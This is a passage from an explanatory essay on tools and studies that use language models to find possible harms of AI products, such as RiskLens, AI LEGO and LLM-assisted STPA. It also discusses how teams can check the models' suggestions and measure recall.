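The story program builds on earlier tools. AHA!, from 2023, uses a grid of the people a system affects and the ways it could go wrong, and a language model writes an example of harm for each combination. For the letting agency, the example for "neighbour" and "ignores an urgent message" might be a flooded ceiling. Farsight, from 2024, helps developers while they write instructions for a language model by finding reports of past incidents that resemble what they are building. A language model then suggests how people might use the product, whom it could affect and what harm it could do, and the developer can edit the suggestions.

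Both tools automate much of the target-first pass. They can list people the team has forgotten, but their only information about the product is the team's description of it. If that description leaves out the overnight update of the tenancy records, a model is unlikely to list the possibility that a former flatmate could get the new door code.

#### Past incidents

Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) built RiskLens, a tool that chooses past incidents more selectively. They collected 2,034 AI incidents and 10,443 AI products and described each one by features such as the technology, the setting and the users. When someone enters a new product, RiskLens picks the incidents that best match its features and text. A language model then explains how something similar could happen to the new product and suggests what to do about it. For an email marketing tool, RiskLens chose a case in which researchers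 had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simple search for similar text returned one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge.

OpenAI's GPT-4o judged 246 comparisons and preferred RiskLens's choice to the text search's in 212 of them, or 86%. But the researchers had trained RiskLens on ratings from the same model. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which makes the result more credible. A later version won 91% of its comparisons, but the researchers had changed the judging criteria as well as the tool, so the increase doesn't show how much the tool improved.

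A win means only that one incident was more relevant than another. One incident wins even if neither points to the product's worst failure, so the win rate does not measure recall.

Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers, to draw up a plan for assessing a product's risks, use RiskLens, and then revise the plan. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities they were asked about, including completeness. But nobody else rated the plans, and the study had no control group, so people who had spent the same time reading news reports might have rated their revisions just as highly.

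Unlike an invented story, a real incident is evidence that such a failure can happen. But real incidents are a poor guide to new or unreported failures. Participants also found that an incident could be irrelevant for reasons the tool didn't consider, such as a different country's laws or a safeguard the product already had. The researchers added features of this kind to the later version.

#### A tool for mixed teams

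Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a larger effect in *AI LEGO*. Their tool divides the analysis between technical and non-technical staff. Developers lay out their plan for an AI system as a row of blocks, one for each stage of development. Designers and product managers then examine each block with a checklist, and a language model plays the part of people the system could affect.

Eighteen practitioners in six teams tested AI LEGO. With it, they identified almost three times as many design choices that could cause harm (195% more) as they did with Google Docs and an existing guide called Harm Modeling. The harms they found with AI LEGO also scored 1.25 points higher for likelihood on a four-point scale.

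This suggests that the tool produced more and better entries, although the likelihood scores are judgements about systems that nobody had built. AI LEGO also combines several kinds of help, so the result doesn't show how much the language model contributed. A team without the software could try part of the idea. A developer would explain each stage of the plan to a colleague from customer service, who would ask who it could hurt.

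#### Language models and STPA

Language models can also attempt a formal hazard analysis. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT to apply STPA to an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT wasn't reliable enough to work without people, but that carefully combining ChatGPT with human work could produce better results than human experts.

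Models have improved a lot since then, so the first finding may no longer hold. Later researchers have still kept people involved. For example, Hong and colleagues chose among a language model's suggestions for the hiking app.

STPA may suit language models because it has many repetitive steps. If the letting agency's agent can give 15 commands, and the team asks six questions about when each one would be dangerous, the team has 90 questions to answer. A model can draft the answers in minutes. The team then needs to check the diagram especially carefully, because a control missing from the diagram will be missing from all the answers.

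### Checking the suggestions

A language model can suggest more failures than a team could think of, but some will be wrong, and others will be so general that they apply to any product. For example, "the agent may be biased" is true of the letting agency's agent and of almost every other AI system. The team has to replace it with a specific scenario, such as the agent prioritising long, fluent complaints over short ones in poor English.

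An older experiment shows how checking can go wrong. In *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, Mbaka and Tuma (2024) gave 41 master's students 20 security threats, half real and half false, and asked which were real. Some students got advice from GPT-3.5, some got a diagram of the system, some got both, and some got neither:

| Help | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | False threats accepted, out of 10 |
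|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 |

Students who used GPT-3.5 accepted more threats, both real and false. Those who also had the diagram accepted nearly as many false threats as real ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. All the students with GPT-3.5 followed its first advice, and most of them knew little about security.

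This was a pilot with only about ten students in each group, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date. A current model would give better advice, but people who accept its first answer won't catch the mistakes it still makes.

A false entry in a list of failures usually does less harm than a missing one, since checking it wastes only a few minutes of the team's time, while missing a real failure could put a tenant in danger. In the STRIDE replication, pairs of students found between 2.5 and 3.6 correct threats an hour. Counting both students' time, each correct threat took 34 to 48 minutes. If an employee needs three minutes to check each suggestion from a language model, and only one in ten is right, finding each correct one takes 30 minutes. Even a fairly inaccurate model could therefore be worth using, as long as the employee can recognise the correct suggestions.

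The team should also make its own lists before it looks at the model's. Otherwise its members may spend the meeting discussing the model's ideas and miss failures that only they know enough to find. With separate lists, the team can see what the model added and what it missed.

### Which failures happen, and who acts on the list

Almost all of these studies ended soon after the participants finished their analysis. The researchers compared the entries with an answer key or a list of categories, or asked someone for an opinion. They didn't wait to see what went wrong with the products.

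Waiting would also cause a problem, because a good analysis prevents some of the failures it predicts. Suppose the letting agency lists a leaked address as a possible failure and keeps addresses away from its agent. If no address leaks, the prediction looks like a false alarm. Counting how many predictions came true would therefore make the team look worse for having prevented failures.

Incidents that nobody listed are a better measure. Suppose the agency records 12 incidents in its first year, and 9 of them were on its list. The team foresaw 75% of the failures that happened. Its real recall was higher if it also listed and prevented other failures, but it still missed three. The team can also use those three to decide where to look next. If all of them began with a tenant who misunderstood a reply, the team probably spent too little time on users.

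A proper trial of the three passes would randomly assign products to teams that use the passes or teams that work as usual, then compare the incidents. Serious failures are too rare for a small trial to detect a difference reliably. If 2% of products had a serious failure each year, and the passes halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 products in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. They would need far fewer if they also counted near misses and minor incidents, but teams that have learned to look for failures may report more of these.

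There is even less evidence about whether people act on what they find. Two months after the experiment with stories, Nahar and colleagues wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. The six who had seen the surprising stories described changes such as collecting data from a wider range of people, adding expert reviews and checking labels more strictly. The three who had seen ordinary stories reported no concrete changes, although one had passed on ideas from the session to a responsible-AI team. Nine replies are too few to compare the groups, participants who had acted on what they found were probably more likely to reply, and nobody checked the replies.

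A long list of failures doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them, as the ignored warning at Google+ showed. A company can check its own progress by counting how many entries have a plan, a person responsible and a test. If the letting agency has listed 30 failures and finished the work on only eight by launch, its staff should work on the other 22 before looking for more.
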